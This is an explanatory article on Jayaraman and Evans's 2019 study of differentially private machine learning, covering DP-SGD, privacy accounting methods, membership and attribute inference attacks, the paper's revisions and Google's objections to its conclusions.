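# Jayaraman and Evans, "Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice" (2019)

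## Differential privacy and the attacks that test it

In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019), Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans of the University of Virginia studied how much machine-learning models trained with differential privacy reveal about their training data. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how far any one record can influence a result. Developers set the limit by choosing a number called the privacy budget, written ε. Jayaraman and Evans asked how much an attacker with access to a model can learn in practice about its training records, at a given ε and with a given way of calculating it. The paper has two main versions, which reach different conclusions. The proceedings version appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium, a computer security conference, in August 2019. Jayaraman and Evans posted the revised version online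 on 12 August 2019, after objections from researchers at Google.

### What the guarantee permits

The formal definition compares two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. Let M be a randomised algorithm, here an entire training procedure whose output is a finished model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

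Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so when δ is zero, one person's presence in the data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction. That factor is about 1.01 at ε = 0.01, 2.7 at ε = 1, 3,000 at ε = 8 and 22,000 at ε = 10. If a certain kind of model would come out of training with probability 0.0001 without a particular record, including the record could raise that probability to 0.00027 at ε = 1 and to roughly 0.3 at ε = 8. At ε = 10, as Jayaraman and Evans point out in the revised version, it could be as high as 0.9999, and an attacker who saw such a model could be nearly certain that the record was in the training data. The published work they survey in that version used values of ε from 0.01 to 369,200.

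The second number, δ, is the failure probability, a small allowance for exceeding the limit that ε sets. The usual advice is to keep δ below 1/n, where n is the number of records. An algorithm that published one of the n records at random would satisfy the definition with a tiny ε and a δ of about 1/n, but it would give no privacy to the person whose record was published. Jayaraman and Evans trained on 10,000 records and set δ to 0.00001.

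### Training with DP-SGD

A developer could add noise to the finished model, but for a neural network nobody has a useful bound on how much one record can shift the final parameters, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, put the noise inside the training loop instead. Their method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), is the one whose privacy Jayaraman and Evans set out to measure. It runs as follows:

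1. Draw a random batch of records from the training data.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient: the direction in which a change to the model's parameters would most increase its error on that record.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a threshold C, shrink it to length C; otherwise leave it alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
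5. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.
6. Repeat, often for thousands of steps.

With no noise and no clipping threshold, this is ordinary training.

Clipping is necessary because noise can hide a record's effect only if that effect has a known maximum size, called the sensitivity. Gradients have no natural maximum, so a mislabelled or very unusual record can produce one many times larger than the rest, and a fixed amount of noise might not hide its effect on the model. After clipping, adding or removing one record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, so noise proportional to C is enough for any record.

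Ordinary deep learning also uses clipping to keep training stable, but developers usually average the gradients of the whole batch first and clip the average once. This is faster but much worse for privacy. One extreme record can reverse the clipped average, so the sensitivity is 2C instead of C, as *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) and *DataGuard* (2026) both explain. The bigger problem is that batch clipping weakens the signal relative to the noise. With the batches of 200 records that Jayaraman and Evans used, the sum of separately clipped gradients can be as long as 200C if they all point in the same direction, with noise proportional to C, whereas a clipped average can be at most C long, with noise proportional to 2C. In real training the gradients partly cancel and the difference is smaller, but it is still large enough that, in a trial on image data in the revised version of the paper, the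 batch-clipped models learned nothing useful. Jayaraman and Evans reported only per-record clipping from then on.

*Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022) reports an exception to this rule in an intermediate case, where the developer averages small groups of gradients and clips each group's average. The noise needed for the same guarantee grows in proportion to the group size, yet moderately larger groups improved one model that predicted ad clicks, possibly because opposing gradients cancelled before clipping distorted them. Per-record clipping also takes more computing time. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, including Evans, explain in their review *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2024) that gradients can be averaged only after clipping, so a simple implementation wastes much of the speed of modern chips.

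### Adding up the budget

Each step of DP-SGD releases a noisy gradient computed from the training data, which uses some of the privacy budget. The noise in a single step may hide a record well. Over thousands of steps, however, the noise tends to average out while the record keeps shifting the gradient in a similar direction, so the total ε has to grow with the number of steps. Jayaraman and Evans compared four methods of calculating that total, known as accounting methods.

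Naïve composition adds the privacy budgets of the steps, so two steps with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ have a total budget of ε₁ + ε₂, and k steps with budget ε each have a total budget of kε. This bound is always valid but very pessimistic, because it assumes that every step leaks as much as it can.

The other three methods start from the fact that the leakage of a step is itself random. The privacy loss of a particular output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with the record and its probability without. On most draws of the noise this is small, and on some it is negative, meaning that the output points away from the truth. A long run of worst cases is about as likely as a long run of heads. Advanced composition uses this to show that k steps of budget ε cost

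ε√(2k·log(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

in exchange for a slightly larger failure probability. When ε is small the first term dominates, and it grows with the square root of k. For 10,000 steps at ε = 0.01 each, with δ = 0.00001, naïve composition gives a total of 100 and advanced composition gives 5.8. The formula turns against its user when the steps are expensive: once the budget per step passes about 0.69, the second term alone is larger than the naïve sum. Jayaraman and Evans ran into this at their largest budgets, where advanced composition demanded more noise than naïve composition did.

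Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) and Rényi differential privacy (RDP) track the privacy loss in more detail and convert it into ε only at the end. Both use the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart the outputs with and without the record lie. Higher orders of the divergence, written α, give more weight to rare, large losses. For each step, zCDP bounds the divergence at all orders with a single straight line, and the slopes of these lines add up over the steps. For the 10,000 steps above, this gives an ε of 5.3, a modest improvement on advanced composition. RDP adds up the divergences at each order separately, then picks the order that gives the smallest ε. Abadi and colleagues had already used a calculation of this kind, the moments accountant, in their 2016 paper.

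RDP has a big advantage in DP-SGD because it uses the exact shape of Gaussian noise and accounts for the random choice of batches, both of which the general formulas leave out. The random choice matters because a record is left out of most steps and leaks nothing in them. The study's zCDP figures don't account for it. In Google's reply, *That which we call private*, Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) observe that zCDP and RDP are otherwise the same for this kind of training, and that the zCDP figures in the study's June 2019 draft are just weaker bounds. At very small total budgets, though, advanced composition can give a lower figure than RDP, according to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025).

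All four totals are valid upper limits for the same training run, and a developer may quote the smallest. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps, batches of 1% of the data and a noise multiplier σ of 4. The total ε is about 9.34 under advanced composition and about 1.26 under the moments accountant. For a given run, the accounting method changes only the calculated ε, not the noise or the model.

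A developer could instead fix ε first and then calculate the noise required. Guaranteeing an ε of 1.26 would require far more noise under advanced composition than under the moments accountant, and would produce a different, less accurate model. Jayaraman and Evans worked in this direction, training a separate model for each method at each value of ε. The proceedings version of their paper calls advanced composition, zCDP and RDP "relaxed definitions" of differential privacy, while the revised version generally uses "variants".

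### Three attacks

Jayaraman and Evans used three attacks to test what the models leaked about their training data. Two are forms of membership inference, in which the attacker already has a record and guesses whether it was in the training data. A correct guess can be harmful by itself. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data learns that the patient has the disease.

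Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) devised the first attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Their attacker sees only the model's confidence scores, the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer. Models tend to be more confident on records they trained on, but the attacker does not know in advance what that difference looks like for a particular model. So the attacker trains several "shadow models", imitations of the target, on other data of the same kind. The attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, and so can label its scores on different records "in" or "out" and train a classifier to tell them apart. The attacker then applies this classifier to the target's scores on a record to infer whether the target trained on it. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against models trained by Google's commercial service on 10,000 shopping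 records, and 74% against models trained by Amazon's on the same number. Jayaraman and Evans used five shadow models with the same architecture as the target.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, described a membership inference attack that takes much less computation than the shadow-model attack. The attacker needs one query and the model's average loss, a measure of prediction error, on its training data. Developers often publish this figure. The attacker labels a record a member if its loss is below the average, and a non-member otherwise. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, 87% of the records this attack flagged were members, against more than 99% for the shadow-model attack. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, both attacks did barely better than random guessing. Overfitting, a model's tendency to do better on its training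 data than on new data, largely explains such differences. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible. It is not necessary, though, because they also built models that performed equally well on new data but still let an attacker with a secret key identify their members.

The third attack, also from Yeom and colleagues, is attribute inference. The attacker knows most of a record and tries to infer the missing part, such as a genetic marker in a medical file. In the version Jayaraman and Evans ran, the attacker tries every possible value, computes the model's loss for each, and chooses the one whose loss is closest to the average training loss. Neither of their data sets marked any attribute as private, so they picked five at random, attacked each separately, and averaged the results.

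Jayaraman and Evans measure "privacy leakage" for all three attacks as the attacker's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The revised version gives an example with 100 members and 100 non-members. An attacker who correctly identifies all 100 members but also flags 30 non-members has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.3, so the advantage is 0.7. Guessing at random gives an advantage of 0 on average, and so does calling everyone a member. For attribute inference, the advantage is how often the attacker is right about training records minus how often the attacker is right about other people's records. The subtraction matters because people can use a good model to learn facts about the whole population, such as that a visible trait goes with a disease. Such a fact exposes people outside the training data as much as those in it, and differential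 privacy does not guarantee that it stays hidden.

Advantage is a coarse measure. An attacker who flags 30% of the members and no non-members scores 0.3, and so does one who flags all the members and 70% of the non-members, although the first is far more dangerous to the people concerned.

Yeom and colleagues also proved that differential privacy caps the advantage of any membership attack at a level that depends on ε, so measured leakage can be compared with the guarantee. A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on leakage that holds against every attacker, including one who knows the training procedure, reads the model's parameters and controls all the other records in the data. An attack gives a lower bound, since the model leaks at least as much as the attack extracts. If the attack does better than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026),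 in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, describe how auditors use this to test software that is supposed to be private. A failed attack doesn't prove the claim true, because a better one might succeed.

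## What Jayaraman and Evans measured and concluded

Both versions of the paper begin their argument with a survey of the ε values other researchers had used. Jayaraman and Evans found that simple tasks needed only small values. Counting programs, such as those that find frequent patterns in data, worked well with ε close to 1. Models that sort records into two groups mostly worked with 1 or less, and two early ones, trained on about 45,000 census records, used 0.2. These models have an error function with a single lowest point, so their designers could prove how far one record might move the solution and add only as much noise as that required.

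No such proof exists for deep learning, where the budgets were far larger. One system for classifying handwritten digits had an ε of 100. Another, by Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov, had an ε of 369,200 because its budget grew in proportion to the number of parameters in the model. Tighter accounting brought these figures down. Abadi and colleagues reported 2 for digits and 8 for small colour images, and other deep-learning papers in the survey ranged up to 21.5. Jayaraman and Evans object that developers tended to pick whatever ε gave acceptable accuracy. The revised version adds that they often did so "without any consideration of privacy". There was little evidence about what an attacker could learn at any of these values, and the experiments were meant to provide some.

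### The experiments

Jayaraman and Evans used two data sets, each with 100 classes. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs of everyday objects. The researchers compressed each photograph to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the images differ most. Purchase-100 holds 200,000 customer records showing which of 100 popular products each customer bought, and its classes are buying styles. For each data set, they trained on 10,000 records, tested on another 10,000, and kept the rest for the shadow models.

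Jayaraman and Evans trained two kinds of model. Logistic regression scores each class with a weighted sum of the inputs, which takes about 5,000 weights for the compressed images. The neural network has two hidden layers of 256 units each. According to the slides for their conference talk, it has 103,936 parameters, about ten for every training record, so it has much more capacity to memorise training data than the logistic regression model.

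Jayaraman and Evans tried eleven values of ε from 0.01 to 1000 under each of the four accounting methods, with δ fixed at 0.00001, and averaged five training runs at each setting. Two choices probably made the private models look worse than they had to. They tuned the penalty on large parameters for the non-private model and used the same penalty for the private ones. They also trained every model from scratch, whereas Abadi and colleagues had started from parameters learned beforehand.

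### How much accuracy the models lost

Accuracy loss is the share of the non-private model's test accuracy that the private model gives up. The non-private network was right on only 16.8% of the CIFAR-100 test images. Guessing at random is right 1% of the time, so a loss of about .94 means that the private network learned nothing. The proceedings version gives these losses for the CIFAR-100 network:

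| ε | Naïve composition | Advanced composition | zCDP | RDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .94 | .94 | .92 | .94 |
| 10 | .94 | .93 | .91 | .53 |
| 100 | .91 | .93 | .52 | .32 |
| 500 | .54 | .79 | .28 | .27 |
| 1000 | .36 | .71 | .22 | .24 |

Even with RDP, the network was at chance level at ε = 1 and had lost about half its accuracy at ε = 10. With naïve composition it was still close to guessing at ε = 100. (The running text of both versions puts the loss for zCDP and RDP at about .24 at ε = 100. That conflicts with the table and fits its figures for ε = 1000 much better.)

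Logistic regression lost less accuracy to the noise. In the proceedings version, the CIFAR-100 model under RDP lost .51 of its accuracy at ε = 1, .09 at ε = 10 and .02 at ε = 50. The Purchase-100 logistic regression model lost .87 at ε = 1, .28 at ε = 10 and .08 at ε = 100. The Purchase-100 neural network came close to its non-private accuracy of 60.5% only at ε = 1000, and only with zCDP or RDP. With naïve composition, it still lost .37 at that ε.

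In the proceedings version, Jayaraman and Evans write that no ε gave effective privacy for a CIFAR-100 logistic regression model that did better than random guessing. Their own table seems to conflict with this. With RDP at ε = 1, the model's accuracy was about 7.6%, compared with 15.5% without privacy and 1% for guessing. That accuracy is poor but well above guessing, and ε = 1 is a strong guarantee by the survey's standards. The revised version omits the remark.

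### What membership inference found

For the membership attacks, Jayaraman and Evans gave the attacker 20,000 records, half of them from the training data. The CIFAR-100 network leaked most under RDP at ε = 1000, where the loss-based attack of Yeom and colleagues reached an advantage of 0.399 and the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues reached 0.277. With naïve composition, which requires much more noise for the same ε, the shadow-model attack reached only 0.034. These figures are the same in both versions.

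The conference slides add that the loss-based attack had an advantage of 0.72 against the network without any privacy protection, so even the small amount of noise at ε = 1000 removed almost half of the measured leakage. RDP at ε = 10 and naïve composition at ε = 500 gave the same advantage, 0.07, and the same accuracy loss, 0.53.

Logistic regression on CIFAR-100 leaked far less than the neural network. The revised version gives an average advantage of 0.10 for the loss-based attack under RDP at ε = 1000, and the slides give 0.12 with no privacy. Overfitting explains most of the difference between the two kinds of model, because the attacks exploit the gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones. The non-private network classified all of its training images correctly but only 16.8% of new ones, while logistic regression got 22.5% of its training images right and 15.5%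 of new ones. Because this smaller gap gives the attacks little to exploit, logistic regression's low leakage is weak evidence that the noise protects anyone.

All these measurements are far below the maximum the guarantee allows. Yeom and colleagues' cap on the advantage is e^ε − 1. The advantage can never exceed 1, so the cap places no limit on it once ε is above about 0.69. The gap between the cap and the measurements became the main finding of the revised version.

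In an experiment that appears only in the revised version, Jayaraman and Evans tested whether the same records are exposed every time or whether the random noise determines which are at risk. They trained the CIFAR-100 network five times on the same records, with RDP at ε = 1000, and attacked each copy. In a single run, the attack correctly flagged about 6,150 of the 10,000 members, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.74, meaning that 74% of the records it flagged were members. It flagged 2,386 members in all five runs, and the PPV among records flagged every time was 0.82.

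If the five runs had been independent, the attack would have correctly flagged only about 880 members in all five. Exposure therefore depends heavily on the record itself. But the attack also flagged roughly 520 non-members as members in all five runs, where independence predicts about four. Some records evidently look like training data whether or not the model was trained on them, perhaps because they are easy to classify.

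A single non-private network leaked much more, with the attack finding 7,716 members at a PPV of 0.94. The noise at ε = 1000 therefore reduced the harm considerably, even though the attacker could compare five private models and had only one non-private model. Jayaraman and Evans concede that an attacker would rarely get five models trained on identical data, but a company that regularly retrains its model on mostly the same records creates a similar situation.

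The other models showed no such clear benefit. For logistic regression on CIFAR-100, the attack on the non-private model found 5,179 members with a PPV of 0.56, only slightly better than guessing, so there was little leakage for the noise to prevent. On Purchase-100, the attack found 9,461 members with a PPV of 0.64 on the non-private network, and 3,807 members in all five runs of the private network with a PPV of 0.66. The noise reduced the number of members exposed, but the attacker could be just as confident about those still exposed.

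### What attribute inference found

The attribute inference attack had little advantage at small privacy budgets. For logistic regression on CIFAR-100, the proceedings version reports an advantage below 0.02 under every accounting method at "meaningful privacy budgets". With naïve composition, the advantage was 0.005 at ε = 10, which is within the margin of error, and 0.093 at ε = 1000.

It is hard to say what these figures mean for anyone's privacy, because Jayaraman and Evans picked the attributes at random rather than choosing details known to be sensitive. In the compressed CIFAR-100 data, an attribute is one of the 50 numbers that summarise a photograph, which has no obvious counterpart in a medical or financial record.

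### The conclusion and its limits

Both versions conclude that private training rarely offers an acceptable compromise on complex tasks. In the proceedings version, settings that keep the model accurate "provide little effective privacy", while settings with strong privacy produce useless models. The revised version claims more narrowly that the accurate settings provide meaningless privacy guarantees. The change matters because the attacks often found little leakage even where the guarantee was meaningless.

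The CIFAR-100 network supports this conclusion best. A developer who wants a guarantee as strong as those common in simple tasks has to choose an ε of about 1, at which the network learns nothing. Keeping even two-thirds of the accuracy requires an ε of about 100 with the best accounting method available. At that level, the formula allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^100, which is effectively no restriction. Any protection the model still has comes from the noise's effect on real attackers, which ε doesn't describe. Jayaraman and Evans make this point in both versions of the paper, and they cite earlier work in which noise corresponding to an ε of a billion was enough to stop an attack that extracts memorised text from a model.

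The general claim is broader than the evidence for it. The models were small, and 10,000 records is very little data for a task with 100 classes. Even without privacy, the CIFAR-100 network misclassified more than four out of five images, so the experiment shows how much accuracy a weak model loses when privacy is added. Larger data sets and better training methods could change the accuracy figures, and in later work they did.

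The attacks were also simple and dated from 2016 and 2017. Jayaraman and Evans stress that their measurements are lower bounds, and warn that "attacks only get better". A few people can also be severely exposed even when the average advantage is low.

Finally, half of the attacker's candidates were members. Jayaraman and Evans defend this as a deliberately high-risk setting, but it makes the attack easier than usual. Someone who wants to know which residents of a city were in a hospital's training data has to pick a few members out of a very large number of non-members, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct guesses.

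### Fewer members and stronger attacks

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, dropped the equal split between members and non-members. They argue that researchers should report PPV alongside advantage, because advantage ignores how common members are. In one of their examples, ε is 5, there are 100 non-members for every member, and the attacker wrongly flags 1% of the non-members. The guarantee allows an advantage as high as 0.98, but the PPV can't exceed about 0.5, so at least half of the people the attacker labels as members were not in the data.

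They also derived a tighter upper bound on the attacker's advantage, which depends on the attacker's false positive rate and never exceeds 1. When δ is zero, the bound's highest value is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.99 at ε = 5. The older formula gives 1.7 and 147 for the same values of ε.

Their attacks let the attacker choose how cautious to be by training a model similar to the target, trying different cut-offs on it, and keeping the one that best suits the goal, such as a very low false positive rate. Choosing the cut-off was not enough by itself to give the loss-based attack a very low false positive rate. On an enlarged version of the purchase data, a non-private model had a loss of zero on about 960 of 10,000 non-members, so no cut-off on the loss could bring the false positive rate much below 10%.

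In a new attack called Merlin, the attacker adds a little random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the model's loss goes up. Training tends to leave a model near a low point of the loss on the records it has seen, so most small changes to those records make the loss worse. A second attack, Morgan, flags a record only if it passes the Merlin test and its loss falls within a certain range. The range excludes records with extremely low loss, since the model predicts many of these well whether or not it trained on them.

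Against non-private models trained on the purchase data, Morgan reached a PPV of 98% with equal numbers of members and non-members, and 97.5% with ten non-members per member, while the loss-based attack's PPV fell from 73% to 21%. Morgan achieves this by labeling very few people as members. Its advantage in the balanced test was 0.001, equivalent to about ten members out of 10,000. Measured by advantage, as in the 2019 paper, the attack would appear almost ineffective, although it identifies those few people almost with certainty.

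The results for private models are less clear. With equal numbers of members and non-members, Morgan averaged a PPV of 95% at ε = 10, compared with 59% for the loss-based attack, though the results varied a lot between runs. Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that private models can be vulnerable at privacy budgets that are too large to give a meaningful guarantee but still too small to produce a useful model. They judge the private models not to be vulnerable when non-members outnumber members, because the best PPV was about 48% with two non-members per member and about 17% with ten.

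The larger number of non-members can't account for that whole drop. An attack with a PPV of 95% in the balanced test would still reach about 90% with twice as many non-members, if its error rates stayed the same. The 95% figure probably comes from a few flagged records, so it is weak evidence of a general danger at ε = 10.

### Attributes that people would want to hide

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, returned to attribute inference with characteristics that can be sensitive in real life. They used Texas hospital records and US census records, trained each model on 50,000 records, and tried to infer attributes such as ethnicity and race. They also compared the attacks with imputation, which the 2019 study had not done. Imputation means filling in a missing value from a person's other details and general knowledge of the population, without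 access to the model. If imputation does as well as the attack, the attacker gains nothing from access to the model.

The attack of Yeom and colleagues, which the 2019 study had used, failed this comparison. In three of four tests it was even less accurate than always guessing the most common value. Jayaraman and Evans also tried a modified version that weights the model's confidence by the probability from imputation. It beat the simple guess in all four tests but was only about as accurate as imputation alone, so using the model added little accuracy.

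Jayaraman and Evans then designed an attack for someone who can look inside the model. It finds the ten neurons whose activity is most closely related to the sensitive value and uses them to rank the candidates. The attack was most useful to someone who knew little about the population. When the attacker had only 50 other hospital records to learn from, 24% of the 100 patients that imputation ranked as most likely to be Hispanic were Hispanic, compared with 47% for the new attack. With 5,000 records, imputation reached 62%, and using the model added almost nothing.

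Differential privacy did not help against the attack, which was still right about 46% of the time at ε = 1 with 50 known records. The attack worked about equally well on patients whose records were not in the training data, so the model revealed patterns in the population, which differential privacy does not protect. The leakage was 0.01 by the 2019 measure. When Jayaraman and Evans removed the most exposed patients from the training data and retrained the model without privacy noise, more than half of those patients remained exposed.

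The accuracy of these private models also bears on the 2019 conclusion. At ε = 1, the model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $90,000 kept its full accuracy of 86%. The accuracy of the hospital model, which chose among 100 surgical procedures, fell from 46% to 30%. This loss is substantial, but a 100-class network trained at ε = 1 was no longer useless, as it had been in 2019 with one-fifth as much training data.

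## Whether tighter accounting methods weaken privacy

In the proceedings version, Jayaraman and Evans report as their main finding that relaxed definitions of differential privacy, which let developers add less noise, "also increase the measured privacy leakage". Úlfar Erlingsson, Ilya Mironov, Ananth Raghunathan and Shuang Song of Google rejected this interpretation. They objected first to the word "relaxed", because relaxing a definition in security research usually means assuming a weaker attacker. Advanced composition, zCDP and RDP assume the same attacker as before and calculate the worst case more precisely, so Erlingsson and colleagues consider them strict improvements. Recalculating the ε of a finished model does not change what the model leaks.

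The two sides accept the same measurements but compare different pairs of models. Jayaraman and Evans compare models that have the same stated ε but different amounts of noise, while Erlingsson and colleagues keep the amount of noise the same and let the stated ε differ.

### Equal ε and equal noise

A table in the proceedings version shows how many of the 10,000 training records the loss-based attack exposed when the attacker accepted a false positive rate of 5%. These are the figures for logistic regression on CIFAR-100, first at ε = 10 and then at the ε where each model had lost about half its accuracy:

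| Accounting method | Accuracy loss at ε = 10 | Members exposed at ε = 10 | ε at a loss of about .5 | Exact loss | Members exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve composition | .90 | 0 | 100 | .48 | 152 |
| Advanced composition | .87 | 0 | 100 | .53 | 138 |
| zCDP | .47 | 137 | 10 | .47 | 137 |
| RDP | .09 | 329 | 1 | .51 | 122 |

At ε = 10, the model trained with naïve composition exposes nobody because the noise kept it from learning almost anything. The tighter methods look worse by comparison, and Jayaraman and Evans accordingly describe naïve and advanced composition as resistant to the attack up to ε = 10, zCDP up to 1 and RDP only up to 0.05.

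Accuracy loss is a reasonable stand-in for the amount of noise, since the models share their training data and settings. At a loss of about .5, the differences in exposure nearly disappear, and naïve composition exposes the most members of the four methods. The same happens with less noise, where naïve composition at ε = 500 exposes 328 members with a loss of .10 and RDP at ε = 10 exposes 329 with a loss of .09. Jayaraman and Evans write in the proceedings version that leakage follows the amount of noise each method adds, which is also Google's explanation.

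Erlingsson and colleagues use the same table to make the comparison at equal loss. Their account has two slips, neither of which affects the argument. They print 157 instead of 137 for zCDP, and they describe the loss column as cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error. The column shows accuracy loss, since guessing at random gives 1 − 0.01/0.155 = .935, which matches the table's values at the smallest budgets.

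An attacker who flags 5% of records at random would flag about 500 of the 10,000 members, so a count of 0 or 329 is hard to explain as the result of a single attack. The counts would make sense if Jayaraman and Evans had included only members flagged in all five training runs, but the proceedings version does not mention this. The counts can still be used to compare methods if the researchers counted the same way for each.

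The neural network's results are less consistent. At a loss of about .53, the attack exposed 58 members under naïve composition at ε = 500 and 108 under RDP at ε = 10, although its average advantage was the same. The accounting method can't explain this difference, because it affects training only through the amount of noise. Random variation between runs is a more likely cause, and the table gives no margins of error.

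### One noise level with three values of ε

Erlingsson and colleagues also reproduced the experiment on Purchase-100 in a way that avoids matching models by accuracy. For a single noise level, they calculated a total ε of 10 under RDP, 8,421 under naïve composition and 37,722 under advanced composition. The attack's success rate at that noise level was 7.8%, regardless of the accounting method.

Advanced composition gives the largest total here because the privacy loss at each step is large. The figures are consistent with about 5,000 steps, the number needed for 100 passes through 10,000 records in batches of 200. The loss per step would then be about 1.68, far above 0.69, the level at which the advanced formula becomes worse than simple addition. The formula gives a total of about 37,500 for 5,000 such steps.

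The gap between naïve composition and RDP is much wider in this reproduction than in the original study, where naïve composition at ε = 500 roughly matched RDP at ε = 10. This is probably because Jayaraman and Evans summed the privacy budget over passes through the data instead of over steps. They report that advanced composition needs more noise than naïve composition once ε exceeds the number of passes, which fits a sum over about 100 passes. Such a sum is valid if each record appears in only one batch per pass. Naïve composition can therefore give very different totals for similar training, depending on what the developer counts as a step.

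### What an attack can prove about ε

The dispute also led to a better formula for comparing measured leakage with the guarantee. For a given record, let t be the probability that the attacker flags it if it was in the training data, and f the probability that the attacker flags it if it was not. The attacker's advantage is t − f, and differential privacy requires that

t ≤ e^ε · f + δ.

Yeom and colleagues assumed that δ is zero. Subtracting f from both sides then gives t − f ≤ (e^ε − 1)f. Since f is at most 1, the advantage is at most e^ε − 1, the cap that exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, once ε passes 0.69. The derivation is correct, but the cap is looser than necessary because an attacker for whom f is 1 flags every non-member and has no advantage.

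Google's note has a better limit. The inequality above also means that f is at least e^(−ε)(t − δ). Putting this smallest possible f into t − f, and using the fact that t is at most 1, gives

advantage ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) + δe^(−ε).

This limit is below 1 for every ε if δ is below 1. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) describes how later researchers tightened it again.

 The guarantee limits missed members as well as flagged ones, so 1 − f can be at most e^ε(1 − t) + δ. Adding this to the first inequality and rearranging gives

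advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1),

a limit that researchers published in 2020. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that it is tight, meaning that in some cases an attacker can actually reach it. When δ is zero, it equals the highest value of the bound that Jayaraman and colleagues derived in the same year.

In the proceedings version, Jayaraman and Evans write that the theoretical limit "falls off the graph" before the attacks find any measurable leakage, and conclude that the guarantee has little practical value beyond small budgets. This is partly due to the loose formula. The tight formula still limits the advantage to 0.76 at ε = 2, but barely restricts it by ε = 5. The conclusion therefore holds for the budgets at which the neural networks were useful.

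Each formula also works in reverse, turning a measured advantage into the smallest ε that could have allowed it. The table does this for three measurements on the CIFAR-100 network, ignoring δ, which is too small to matter here:

| Model | Measured advantage | Smallest ε, Yeom and colleagues | Smallest ε, Google's note | Smallest ε, tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDP, stated ε = 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
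| RDP, stated ε = 1000 | 0.399 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| No privacy noise | 0.72 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 1.82 |

With Google's formula, an advantage of 0.399 against a model with a stated ε of 1000 shows only that ε is at least about 0.51. These numbers are illustrations because they lack confidence intervals, which the privacy audits developed after 2019 provide. An average advantage can prove little about ε. Even for the network without noise, which has no finite ε, the attack shows only that ε is at least 1.82. To prove that ε is at least 10, an attacker would need an advantage of about 0.9999.

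The positive predictive value (PPV) gives a slightly stronger lower bound on ε. With equal numbers of members and non-members and δ at zero, PPV can't exceed 1/(1 + e^(−ε)). The attack's PPV of 0.74 at a stated ε of 1000 therefore implies that ε is at least about 1.05, a bound still far below the stated value.

### How the paper changed

Jayaraman and Evans posted the first draft on 24 February 2019 under a more combative title, *When Relaxations Go Bad*. They wrote that the relaxed definitions limit the expected privacy loss instead of the worst case, "and hence may allow some individuals to be exposed". In a talk with the same title the next day, Jayaraman concluded that relaxed definitions "make the privacy budget look small, but may leak more".

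The draft confuses averaging over the random noise with averaging over data sets. zCDP and RDP average over the noise, but their limits must hold for every pair of neighbouring data sets, and so for every person. One of Jayaraman's slides contains the same mistake, in a formula that averages over the data sets as well as the noise. A definition of that kind could allow weak protection for a few people as long as the rest were well protected.

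The claim about worst-case bounds is partly true. Gaussian noise gives no finite ε when δ is zero, so some failure probability always remains. But this comes from the shape of the noise, and no accounting method can remove it. In one respect, zCDP and RDP are stricter than a single pair of ε and δ. An algorithm that publishes one random record can satisfy such a pair, but it fails both zCDP and RDP, even though they are called relaxed definitions, because its Rényi divergence is infinite.

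The measurements in the February talk were consistent with Google's later interpretation. For logistic regression at ε = 500, advanced composition, zCDP and RDP had almost the same accuracy loss, between .06 and .07, and exposed 103, 109 and 101 members at a 1% false positive rate. The methods differed far more in the proceedings version. RDP's accuracy loss at ε = 10 fell from .89 in the talk to .09 in the proceedings. Between the two versions, Erlingsson had persuaded Jayaraman and Evans that it was important to clip each record's gradient separately, and they found that doing so widened the differences between methods.

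Jayaraman and Evans posted a third version on 1 June with the paper's present title and a new main finding, that "there is no way to obtain privacy for free". In the proceedings version, they corrected their description of the accounting methods, explaining that these limit the worst-case loss except with probability δ. They also thanked Erlingsson for pointing out "key misunderstandings" in an early version. They still claimed that relaxed definitions increase leakage, and presented the study as the first to measure the "excess privacy leakage" these definitions cause.

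In the revised version of 12 August, Jayaraman and Evans no longer present that claim as their main finding. They stress the "huge gap" between what attacks can infer and what differential privacy guarantees. They now explain that the variants don't change the noise by themselves, but give less privacy at the same ε. They also removed the table of exposed members for logistic regression. In the acknowledgements, they thank Erlingsson again and add Brendan McMahan, one of the inventors of DP-SGD, for suggestions that made the paper clearer.

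The older conclusion remained in places. Four days after the revision, Jayaraman and Evans's closing slides included both the need to bridge the gap and the line "Privacy doesn't come for free". In July 2026, the USENIX website still carried their abstract from the proceedings, which states the original main finding.

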